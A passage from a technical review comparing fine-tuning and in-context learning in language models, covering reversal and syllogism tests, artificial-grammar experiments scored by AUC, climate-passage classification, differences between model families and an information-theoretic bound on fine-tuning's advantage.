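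The two methods differed most on an existing dataset of fictional celebrities. Each training sentence gives a name and then a description, such as "the director of" an invented film. The test gives the description and asks the model to choose among four names. Gemini was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, scoring far below the 25% expected from guessing. It kept choosing names that had appeared at the end of some training sentence, regardless of the description.

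In-context learning had a smaller lead on the nonsense comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense itself was the cause. When they replaced the celebrities' names with made-up words, in-context learning did much worse on that dataset too. Their main results may therefore understate how well a model can use documents about plausible subjects.

The second kind of test used syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two statements. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. The model had to choose among six statements, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Fine-tuning did better than that, perhaps because some valid conclusions resemble the training sentences, but in-context learning did much better than fine-tuning.

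The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with every noun, verb and adjective replaced by a nonsense word. Gemini did worse with very long prompts, so the researchers used a random eighth of the articles for in-context learning. In-context learning still did better than fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms, despite using fewer articles. It had almost no advantage on categories about which the articles gave only one fact. Fine-tuning got some reversals right on this dataset, probably because other facts about the same category pointed to the answer.

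Model size again affected which method did better. On the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on syllogisms. In a separate experiment, the model had to learn from worked examples an invented rule for transforming formulas. In-context learning did better when there were few examples but gained little from more, while fine-tuning kept improving.

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

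Since Gemini could draw these conclusions when the documents were in its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had it write them down and then trained on them. In one version, the model rephrased and reversed single sentences. Its instructions included the example of turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the other, the model had all the documents in its prompt and listed what followed from each one combined with the rest.

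Fine-tuning on the enlarged data came close to in-context learning on the celebrities and often beat it on the animals and objects. This improvement does not show that fine-tuning had begun to generalize in a new way. The model had already done the reasoning in context when it wrote out the reversal of a sentence, so the training data contained the answer to the test question.

A follow-up on Gemini 2.5 Flash supports this. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned the model on two sets of facts and added inferences for only one. The added inferences did not improve results on the other set compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

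Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers after it had written out its reasoning, worked better. The model learned to recall relevant facts one by one and combine them. It then did about as well on syllogisms as in-context learning did, and the skill carried over to facts not used in the reinforcement learning. The model still struggled with reversals that it could not reach indirectly. It could propose candidate answers and check each against the facts it recalled, but its checks were unreliable, and in-context learning did much better.

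Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found the same gap in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They wrote 75 short news items, each with five multiple-choice questions. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. They tested six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest struggled even with the news item in the prompt. Models with 3 billion or more parameters did well with in-context learning but poorly after training on the item.

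Training on questions and answers that the model had written about each item almost closed the gap for the larger models in mathematics and coding. It helped less with news about science, sport or politics, and it failed almost completely when each training text began with the news item itself. Park and colleagues suggest that the model could already predict the answer from the item in its context, so in-context learning left little error for fine-tuning to correct.

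### Learning a task and learning a fact

These results and the HANS results can both be right because the two kinds of test differ in what the model has to remember. A HANS item includes both of its sentences, and whether one entails the other doesn't depend on anything the model has read before. The sixteen examples only show the model which question to answer and how, and the change from MNLI to HANS is mostly covariate shift.

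The question about femp and glon, by contrast, does not contain its own answer. A fine-tuned model has to recall the fact from its weights, starting from the end it was not trained to start from, and then reverse it. A prompted model only has to reverse it. A failure after fine-tuning does not show that fine-tuning damaged the model's grasp of reversals, because the model may simply have failed to recall the fact. Fine-tuning can therefore be the better way to teach a model to judge sentence pairs and a much worse way to give it new facts to reason with.

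This does not resolve the conflict with Yin and colleagues' results. Their problems contain everything needed for the answer, as HANS items do, and their examples are ordinary pairs of question and answer. One difference is that the arithmetic task requires a model to pick up the regularity in the demonstrations, whereas on HANS a model does better if it ignores the overlap between the sentences. A method that finds such regularities quickly would do well on the first test and badly on the second. The single pass of training is at least as likely an explanation, and a rerun with more passes could distinguish the two explanations.

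### Inside the model

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on a task simple enough to map completely. The input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the label is one of two meaningless words, "Baz" or "Rud". If each pair is plotted as a point on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels. The line's angle varies between versions of the task. At 45 degrees, for example, the label depends on which number is larger.

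Llama-3-8B received the same examples in the same order under fine-tuning and in-context learning, up to 200 per label, and was tested on all 10,000 pairs. The two methods reached similar accuracy at similar speed but led to different mistakes. The prompted model tended to compare the two numbers even when that was the wrong rule, and the fine-tuned model had a weaker tendency to do so. The prompted model also extended labels along rows and columns it had already seen. When the demonstrations strictly alternated between the labels, it continued the alternation regardless of the numbers.

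To see what the methods did inside the model, Confavreux and colleagues recorded the list of numbers each layer computes for each input and measured how similar these lists were across inputs. After fine-tuning, the lists in the middle layers fell into two clusters, one per label, and most other differences between inputs disappeared. With in-context learning, the model kept distinguishing inputs that had the same label. The clustering was milder with LoRA and also appeared in Qwen3-8B.

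The paper suggests that this loss of detail may be why fine-tuning generalizes less well in some studies. That is plausible when a model later has to answer a different question about the same inputs. It is less convincing for classification, where only the label matters and a discarded detail could just as easily be misleading. The two methods were also equally accurate in this experiment, which did not measure out-of-domain performance because the test pairs came from the same grid as the examples. Confavreux and colleagues describe the link between the internal differences and the models' biases as a correlation.

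### Classification with a 32-billion-parameter model

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) returned to out-of-domain classification with newer models in *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*. The task is to sort passages about climate into four categories: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The training passages come from companies' annual and sustainability reports. The out-of-domain test uses 593 passages from a collection of model disclosures. These passages are much shorter (a median of 151 characters, against 436) and have a different mix of categories.

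They trained four open-weight models, the largest of which was Qwen3-32B, with LoRA on 800 passages and used another 200 to choose the checkpoint. They also prompted the same models with eight randomly chosen demonstrations, or with up to eight that resembled the test passage in wording. Every prompt included short definitions of the categories. The score is macro-F1, which scores each category separately and averages the results, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The table shows the average gain over the same models with no examples, in points out of 100.

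| Method | Gain on corporate reports | Gain on the new source |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 800 training passages | +14.1 | +3.7 |
| Eight random demonstrations | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Demonstrations similar to the test passage | +9.2 | +1.0 |

LoRA lost about three quarters of its advantage on the new source, a result Li and colleagues emphasize. They recommend random demonstrations over similar ones when the source may change. But the fine-tuned models were still about a point better there than the same models with random demonstrations. Neither method hurt performance on average, and the benefit of choosing similar demonstrations depended on the original source as much as the benefit of fine-tuning did.

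The comparison matches the models but gives fine-tuning a hundred times as many labelled passages, so its one-point lead might vanish if both methods had the same number. The fine-tuned models' scores also depended on the prompt. The models were trained with only the category names, and adding the definitions at test time raised their scores on the new source by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

Models given no examples scored higher on the new source, so the drop in LoRA's score between the two sources understates what it lost. Li and colleagues checked this by training two of the smaller models on passages from the new source. Those models scored 74.9 there, against 69.9 after training on corporate reports, a target drop of 5 points. In the other direction, from the new source to corporate reports, the target drop was 10.2 points. Training on passages from the matching source therefore raised scores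 by more than LoRA's average gain on the new source.

Fine-tuning had no clear advantage at larger model sizes, even in domain. For Qwen3-32B, the best prompting method scored slightly higher than LoRA on corporate reports. Li and colleagues also prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but did not fine-tune it, so the largest model in their matched comparison is only slightly larger than the 30-billion-parameter OPT model of 2023.

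## 2026: a repeat on artificial languages

Most of the comparisons so far used English text, which makes it hard to check whether a model saw the test data during pretraining and how much the test data differ from the examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* by teaching models small artificial languages. Fine-tuning beat in-context learning on the language the examples came from, and the two methods did about equally well on altered versions of it.

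This result resembles the 2023 tie at 30 billion parameters, but the altered languages test something different from HANS. The study is more informative about differences between models. They varied much more in how well they learned from a prompt than in how well they learned from fine-tuning, and OPT and Pythia, the only families that Mosbach and colleagues used, were among the weaker at in-context learning.

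### Three requirements for a fair comparison

Ghosh and colleagues ask for a precisely defined task, equal resources for both methods, and a score that is comparable between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one. They blame the mixed results of earlier comparisons on studies that neglected one or more of these requirements.

The task is to learn a formal language, a set of strings that follow explicit rules. A program can check whether a string belongs to the language, and these languages cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The models receive only strings, without instructions, so prompt wording cannot affect the result.

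Ghosh and colleagues treat equal resources as equal data, so both methods get the same example strings and test strings. They don't equalize computation, because the two methods use it at different stages. They score fine-tuning at the best of fifty passes over the data, and in-context learning at the best number of repetitions of the strings in the prompt.

They say the 2023 study failed to meet the requirement of a comparable score. To understand their own score, we first need to look more closely at the languages.

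### How a grammar generates strings

A probabilistic grammar is a list of replacement rules, each with a probability. In Ghosh and colleagues' main grammar, generation starts from the symbol S and replaces one symbol after another until only digits are left. Every symbol except S has two options, each with a probability of 50%:

```
S   → A19
A19 → A18 A16       or  A16 A18 A17
A18 → A15 A14 A13   or  A14 A15 A13
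A17 → A14 A13 A15   or  A13 A14 A15
A16 → A14 A15       or  A15 A14
A15 → A11 A12 A10   or  A12 A10 A11
A14 → A11 A10 A12   or  A10 A11 A12
A13 → A10 A12 A11   or  A12 A11 A10
A12 → 9 8 7         or  8 7
A11 → 6 5           or  6 4 5
A10 → 3 1           or  1 2 3
```

One string in the paper comes from choosing A18 A16 at the top, then A15 A14 A13 for A18 and A15 A14 for A16. The five symbols then expand as follows:

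```
A15 → A11 A12 A10 → 6 5    8 7   3 1
A14 → A10 A11 A12 → 3 1    6 5   8 7
A13 → A10 A12 A11 → 3 1    8 7   6 5
A15 → A11 A12 A10 → 6 5    8 7   3 1
A14 → A11 A10 A12 → 6 4 5  3 1   8 7
```

Joined together, the digits make 6587313165873187656587316453187. Generating it took 23 choices between two options, so its probability is 0.5²³, or about one in 8.4 million. The rules allow roughly 34 billion strings of 30 to 72 digits. To recognize new ones, a model that has seen 1,024 of them has to learn regularities, such as that a 4 occurs only between a 6 and a 5.

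A second grammar has a longer-distance dependency, in which a digit in the middle of each string determines the last digit. Ghosh and colleagues wrote both grammars in three alphabets (digits, Latin letters, and "under-trained" tokens that hardly occurred in the models' pretraining text), which gave them six languages.

### Scoring a model with near misses

The obvious way to test whether a model has learned a language is to measure its loss on new strings, the average surprise per token:

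loss(s) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the string s. With natural logarithms, a model that had learned the grammar perfectly would have a loss of 23 · ln 2 / 31 ≈ 0.51 on the string above.

Ghosh and colleagues give two reasons not to compare the methods by their loss on test strings. First, a fine-tuned model reads the test string alone and with changed weights, while a prompted model reads it after many other strings and with its original weights, so their losses can differ for reasons unrelated to learning. Second, loss also falls on incorrect strings. As Mistral-7B received more examples, its loss dropped on nearly correct strings as well as correct ones.

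They therefore test whether the model gives real strings a lower loss than strings one edit away. An edit adds, deletes or replaces a token at a random position. In the string above, replacing the final 7 with a 2 breaks the rules, since no rule produces 8 2. Deleting the 4 leaves the string valid, because 6 5 is also allowed. The researchers therefore use a parser to make sure that each edited string lies outside the language.

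The score is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of pairs, each made of one real and one edited string, in which the real string has the lower loss. Suppose a model produces these invented losses:

| | Loss | Edited strings with a higher loss |
|---|---|---|
| Real string 1 | 0.55 | 3 of 3 |
| Real string 2 | 0.60 | 2 of 3 |
| Real string 3 | 0.72 | 2 of 3 |
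| Edited strings | 0.58, 0.79, 0.90 | |

The real string wins in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 7/9 ≈ 0.78. Random losses would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

If the same model's loss were 0.3 higher on every string, for example because of prompt formatting, its average loss on real strings would rise from 0.62 to 0.92, but its AUC would still be 0.78. AUC is therefore a better score than raw loss for comparing the two methods, though this argument covers only effects that shift all losses in the same way.

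### Eighteen models, up to 1,024 strings

The 18 models come from six families (Qwen, Mistral, Llama, Gemma, OPT and Pythia) and have 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. None had been instruction-tuned. Each learned from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 strings, with three random draws, and was tested on 1,024 new strings.

Fine-tuning updated all weights in batches of eight strings. With 16 strings, fifty passes make 100 updates, compared with 40 in Mosbach and colleagues' runs; with 1,024 strings, they make 6,400. Ghosh and colleagues likewise object that Yin and colleagues' study of hidden patterns fine-tuned too briefly, for a single pass. In-context learning put the strings in the prompt, separated by marks such as semicolons. The context window limited how many strings each model could use, so OPT and Pythia stopped at 32, while Qwen-2.5-7B could fit all 1,024.

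Choosing each method's best setting probably helped fine-tuning more, because it had fifty versions of the model to choose from, one after each training pass. In-context learning had only one useful setting, since repeating the strings in the prompt made it worse. Ghosh and colleagues also describe no validation strings separate from the test strings, so the chosen pass may have suited the test strings by chance.

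In domain, fine-tuning won on most models, and its lead grew with the number of strings. Every model eventually passed an AUC of 0.99 with enough training strings, such as 512. Among the models with about 7 billion parameters, in-context learning came close on Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. These are the averages by family on the digit version of the main grammar:

| Family | Fine-tuning, 1 to 1,024 strings | In-context learning, up to 32 strings |
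|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns cannot be compared directly, because the fine-tuning averages include runs with up to 1,024 strings, while the in-context averages stop at 32. The large runs also make the fine-tuned families look more alike than they would with few strings, since every model ends up near 1. The right-hand column does allow a fair ranking of the prompted models, and its range of 0.59 to 0.78 is wide given that guessing would score 0.5.

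The difficulty of a string also differed between the methods. Ghosh and colleagues correlated each model's losses when fine-tuned with its losses when prompted, using the same test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Confavreux and colleagues saw something similar on pairs of numbers, where the two methods reached the same accuracy but made different mistakes.

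### Out of domain: changing the rules one at a time

For the out-of-domain test, the models learned the main grammar and were then tested on five altered versions of it. The nearest version produces 1 3 2 where the original has 1 2 3. The next also turns 6 5 into 5 6, and the one after that also turns 9 8 7 into 8 7 9. Two further changes affect the remaining rules, for A10 and A12. The paper prints the changed rules the same as the originals, 3 1 and 8 7, which is probably a misprint for the reversed order.

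The two methods performed about equally on these languages, and both did well only on the nearest one. So fine-tuning's in-domain advantage did not carry over.

Even the nearest language is quite far from the original. Every string contains five or eight pieces generated by A10, and each piece uses the changed rule half the time, so only about 2% of the strings avoid that rule and remain valid in both languages. By the paper's own distance formula, the nearest language is 98% as far from the original as a language built the same way that shares no strings with the original. Both methods still coped with the nearest language, which suggests that they had learned the general structure of the strings, such as which digits go together, more firmly than the exact order within a group.

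A more basic difference from HANS is that this test also changes which strings are correct. HANS is a covariate shift, so a model that had learned the task properly would get the items right. Here, the sequence 1 3 2 is an error in the original language but correct in the altered one. The examples give no hint of the new rule, so a model that had learned the original grammar exactly would have no reason to accept it. It is therefore unsurprising that both methods fail on the more distant languages, and these failures are weak evidence about whether either method protects a model from shortcuts.

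The evidence for equality is also weaker than the summary suggests. The chart in the main text shows Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two of the models on which fine-tuning had little in-domain advantage over in-context learning to lose. Charts for other languages and models are in the appendix, but the paper gives no numerical differences or significance tests for them.

Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless recommend in-context learning when the test language differs from the training language, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged and so preserves the model's general grasp of language. Si and colleagues offered the same explanation in 2022, and the new experiment tests it directly. If unchanged weights helped out of domain, the prompted models should have scored higher on the altered grammars, but they did not.

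When fine-tuning and in-context learning perform equally well, it makes sense to choose between them by the computing resources they need. In Ghosh and colleagues' measurements, in-context learning needed no training and less memory than fine-tuning but considerably more computation for each answer, so it suits a user with few queries better than one with millions.

### The criticism of the 2023 metric

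Ghosh and colleagues say that the 2023 study is the closest to theirs but relies on a "generative" metric that cannot be compared between the two methods. This misdescribes the study, in which Mosbach and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two label words after the same input, not losses on whole texts.

That is almost exactly what Ghosh and colleagues' own test does when they apply it to MNLI. There, the real string is a premise and hypothesis with the correct label, and the near miss is the same text with a wrong label. The test succeeds if the correct version has the lower loss. Since the two strings are identical up to the label, everything before it cancels. For labels of one token each,

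loss(wrong) − loss(correct) = (1/n) · [log P(correct label | text) − log P(wrong label | text)]

This difference is positive whenever the correct label is more probable, which is the rule Mosbach and colleagues use. In both studies, any shift in loss caused by the prompt or the changed weights disappears.

Ghosh and colleagues criticize the 2023 study more strongly in the July 2026 conference proceedings than in their preprint. The proceedings version adds it to a list of comparisons whose conclusions rest on different model sizes, unequal numbers of examples and high variance. The study's variance was certainly high, but Mosbach and colleagues gave both methods the same models and the same sixteen examples.

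### A check on MNLI without HANS

Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI to see whether their findings hold for natural language, using the three original labels and a prompt that defines them. In-domain test pairs came from the same genre as the examples, and out-of-domain pairs came from a different one. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on both, and its advantage grew with the number of examples.

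The 2026 paper sees a contradiction with its results on formal languages, where the lead disappeared out of domain, and blames the vagueness of "out of domain" in natural language. A simpler explanation is that a change of genre is a mild shift. MNLI's crowdworkers wrote hypotheses in the same way for every genre, so a model can rely on word overlap in all ten. The check doesn't include HANS, where that shortcut fails, so it can neither confirm nor contradict the 2023 result on shortcuts, although neither found a penalty for fine-tuning.

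They also suspect that Qwen-2.5-7B had seen MNLI in pretraining, because it did much better than the other models under both methods and appeared six years after the dataset. The dates show only that this was possible. Qwen-2.5-7B also ranked first at in-context learning on the new digit language, which it cannot have seen, so it may just learn better than the others. Contamination is a fair concern with any public dataset, but it would affect a comparison of the two methods at equal model size less than a comparison between models, because both methods start from the same pretrained weights.

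### Did OPT and Pythia make fine-tuning look good?

The differences between model families cast more doubt on the 2023 study than the criticism of its metric does. Mosbach and colleagues matched the models by size, but they tested only OPT and Pythia. On the artificial language, OPT averaged 0.64 with in-context learning and Pythia 0.61, well below the 0.77 or 0.78 of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen. Even Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters did better in context than OPT with 6.7 billion.

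After fine-tuning, OPT's average AUC was 0.91, close to the best family's 0.93. If the same held on HANS, a stronger family would score higher than OPT with in-context learning but about the same with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning's lead of 8 to 12 points on HANS at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters would then shrink, and the tie at 30 billion might become a lead for in-context learning.

An earlier result points the same way. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B scored 58.9% on the lexical overlap part of HANS with eight demonstrations. The OPT model of about that size was at chance when prompted and reached 60% to 62% when fine-tuned. In this comparison, prompting a model from a better family closes most of the gap between prompted and fine-tuned OPT, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts and numbers of examples.

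There is also reason to doubt that the ranking carries over. Prompted OPT beat the fine-tuned version on MNLI itself, by three points at 13 billion parameters and six at 30 billion, and its weakness was specific to HANS. The strong models in Ghosh and colleagues' MNLI check, including Qwen-2.5-7B, also did not reverse the order of the methods.

Confavreux and colleagues, who tested models on pairs of numbers, found a different ranking. Llama-3-8B learned that task better than several newer and larger models, including some from the Qwen and Gemma families. Ghosh and colleagues ranked Llama-3 last and placed the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 in the lowest of three groups. The versions are not identical, but if a general ability to learn in context determined both rankings, closely related models would be unlikely to rank near the top on one task and at the bottom on the other.

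The choice of tokens may be part of the reason. Ghosh and colleagues found that changing only a grammar's alphabet affected in-context learning on Qwen-2.5-7B more than changing the grammar itself. In-context learning did worst with under-trained tokens, while fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the alphabet. A ranking based on strings of digits may therefore depend on how much each model family had learned about digits in pretraining.

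OPT is also limited by its short context window, though this doesn't affect a test with sixteen short examples. To see how much more the models could gain from their prompts, Ghosh and colleagues compared the loss on new strings with the loss on strings already in the prompt. For most models the two losses converged as the prompt grew, so more examples would not have helped. For OPT and Llama-2, with windows of about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, a gap remained when the window was full.

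The ranking also does not cover OPT-30B, the only OPT size at which both methods had some success on HANS. Ghosh and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters because fine-tuning larger models was too expensive, and their largest OPT model had 6.7 billion. They did not test on HANS, so neither study compares the two methods there using Qwen or Mistral and sixteen MNLI or RTE examples. Until someone runs that comparison, the 2023 finding is best read as a result about two model families. In-context learning would plausibly do better in others, but this has not been shown.

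### How far fine-tuning can beat a prompt that fits

A theoretical result from October 2026 helps explain why the family should matter. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure the value of a set of examples by the number of bits it saves in encoding the correct outcome. A model that gives that outcome a probability of 1/8 needs 3 bits, since −log₂(1/8) = 3. If adapting the model raises the probability to 1/2, it needs only 1 bit, so the examples save 2 bits.

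On average, no method can save more than some maximum G, which depends on the data and the pretrained model. Each method falls short of G for two reasons:

average saving = G − storage loss − decoding loss

Storage loss is the information about the test item that the examples contained but the adapted model does not retain. Decoding loss is the information that the model retains but does not use in its prediction. Neither loss can be negative.

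A prompt that fits in the context window has no storage loss, because a transformer, the type of network behind all these models, keeps the whole prompt available. Subtracting the two savings gives

saving by fine-tuning − saving in context = decoding loss in context − (storage loss + decoding loss of fine-tuning)

and therefore fine-tuning can lead by at most the decoding loss in context. Suppose the examples could save 10 bits and the prompted model saves 7. The missing 3 bits must be decoding loss, and even perfect fine-tuning could be only 3 bits ahead. It would win because the prompted model used its examples poorly, never because the examples were missing from the prompt.

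This ceiling is hard to calculate in practice, since G is known only for artificial data. Chlon and Huang used such data to train a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to solve small regression problems from examples. When the examples fitted in its window, they estimated that fine-tuning could beat in-context learning by at most 0.27 to 0.43 bits. Every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse, while in-context learning was 2.7 to 7.0 bits better than the model without examples. When the examples overflowed a window of eight, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning with 128 or more examples.

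The paper uses the inequality in the other direction to put a lower bound on the decoding loss of a real language model, GPT-2 (124 million parameters). After fine-tuning on Shakespeare passages that would also have fitted in its prompt, GPT-2 encoded new passages with 0.35 to 0.55 fewer bits per token than it did with the fine-tuning passages in its prompt instead. Its decoding loss in context must have been at least as large as this difference.

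A model family that is weak at in-context learning has a large decoding loss, which leaves fine-tuning more room to outperform in-context learning. That room shrinks as models learn to use their prompts better, at least for small sets of examples like the sixteen used in 2023. But the savings are measured in bits, and a method can encode the answers in fewer bits without getting more of them right, so the ceiling on savings doesn't translate directly into points of accuracy or AUC.

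Chlon and Huang also assume that the test item and the examples are drawn independently from one task. This assumption fits a prompt with sixteen RTE pairs followed by another RTE pair, or a model that learns a grammar and then sees more strings from it, but not RTE examples followed by HANS, or a grammar whose rules change between the examples and the test. The bound therefore limits fine-tuning's lead over in-context learning in domain, but not out of domain.
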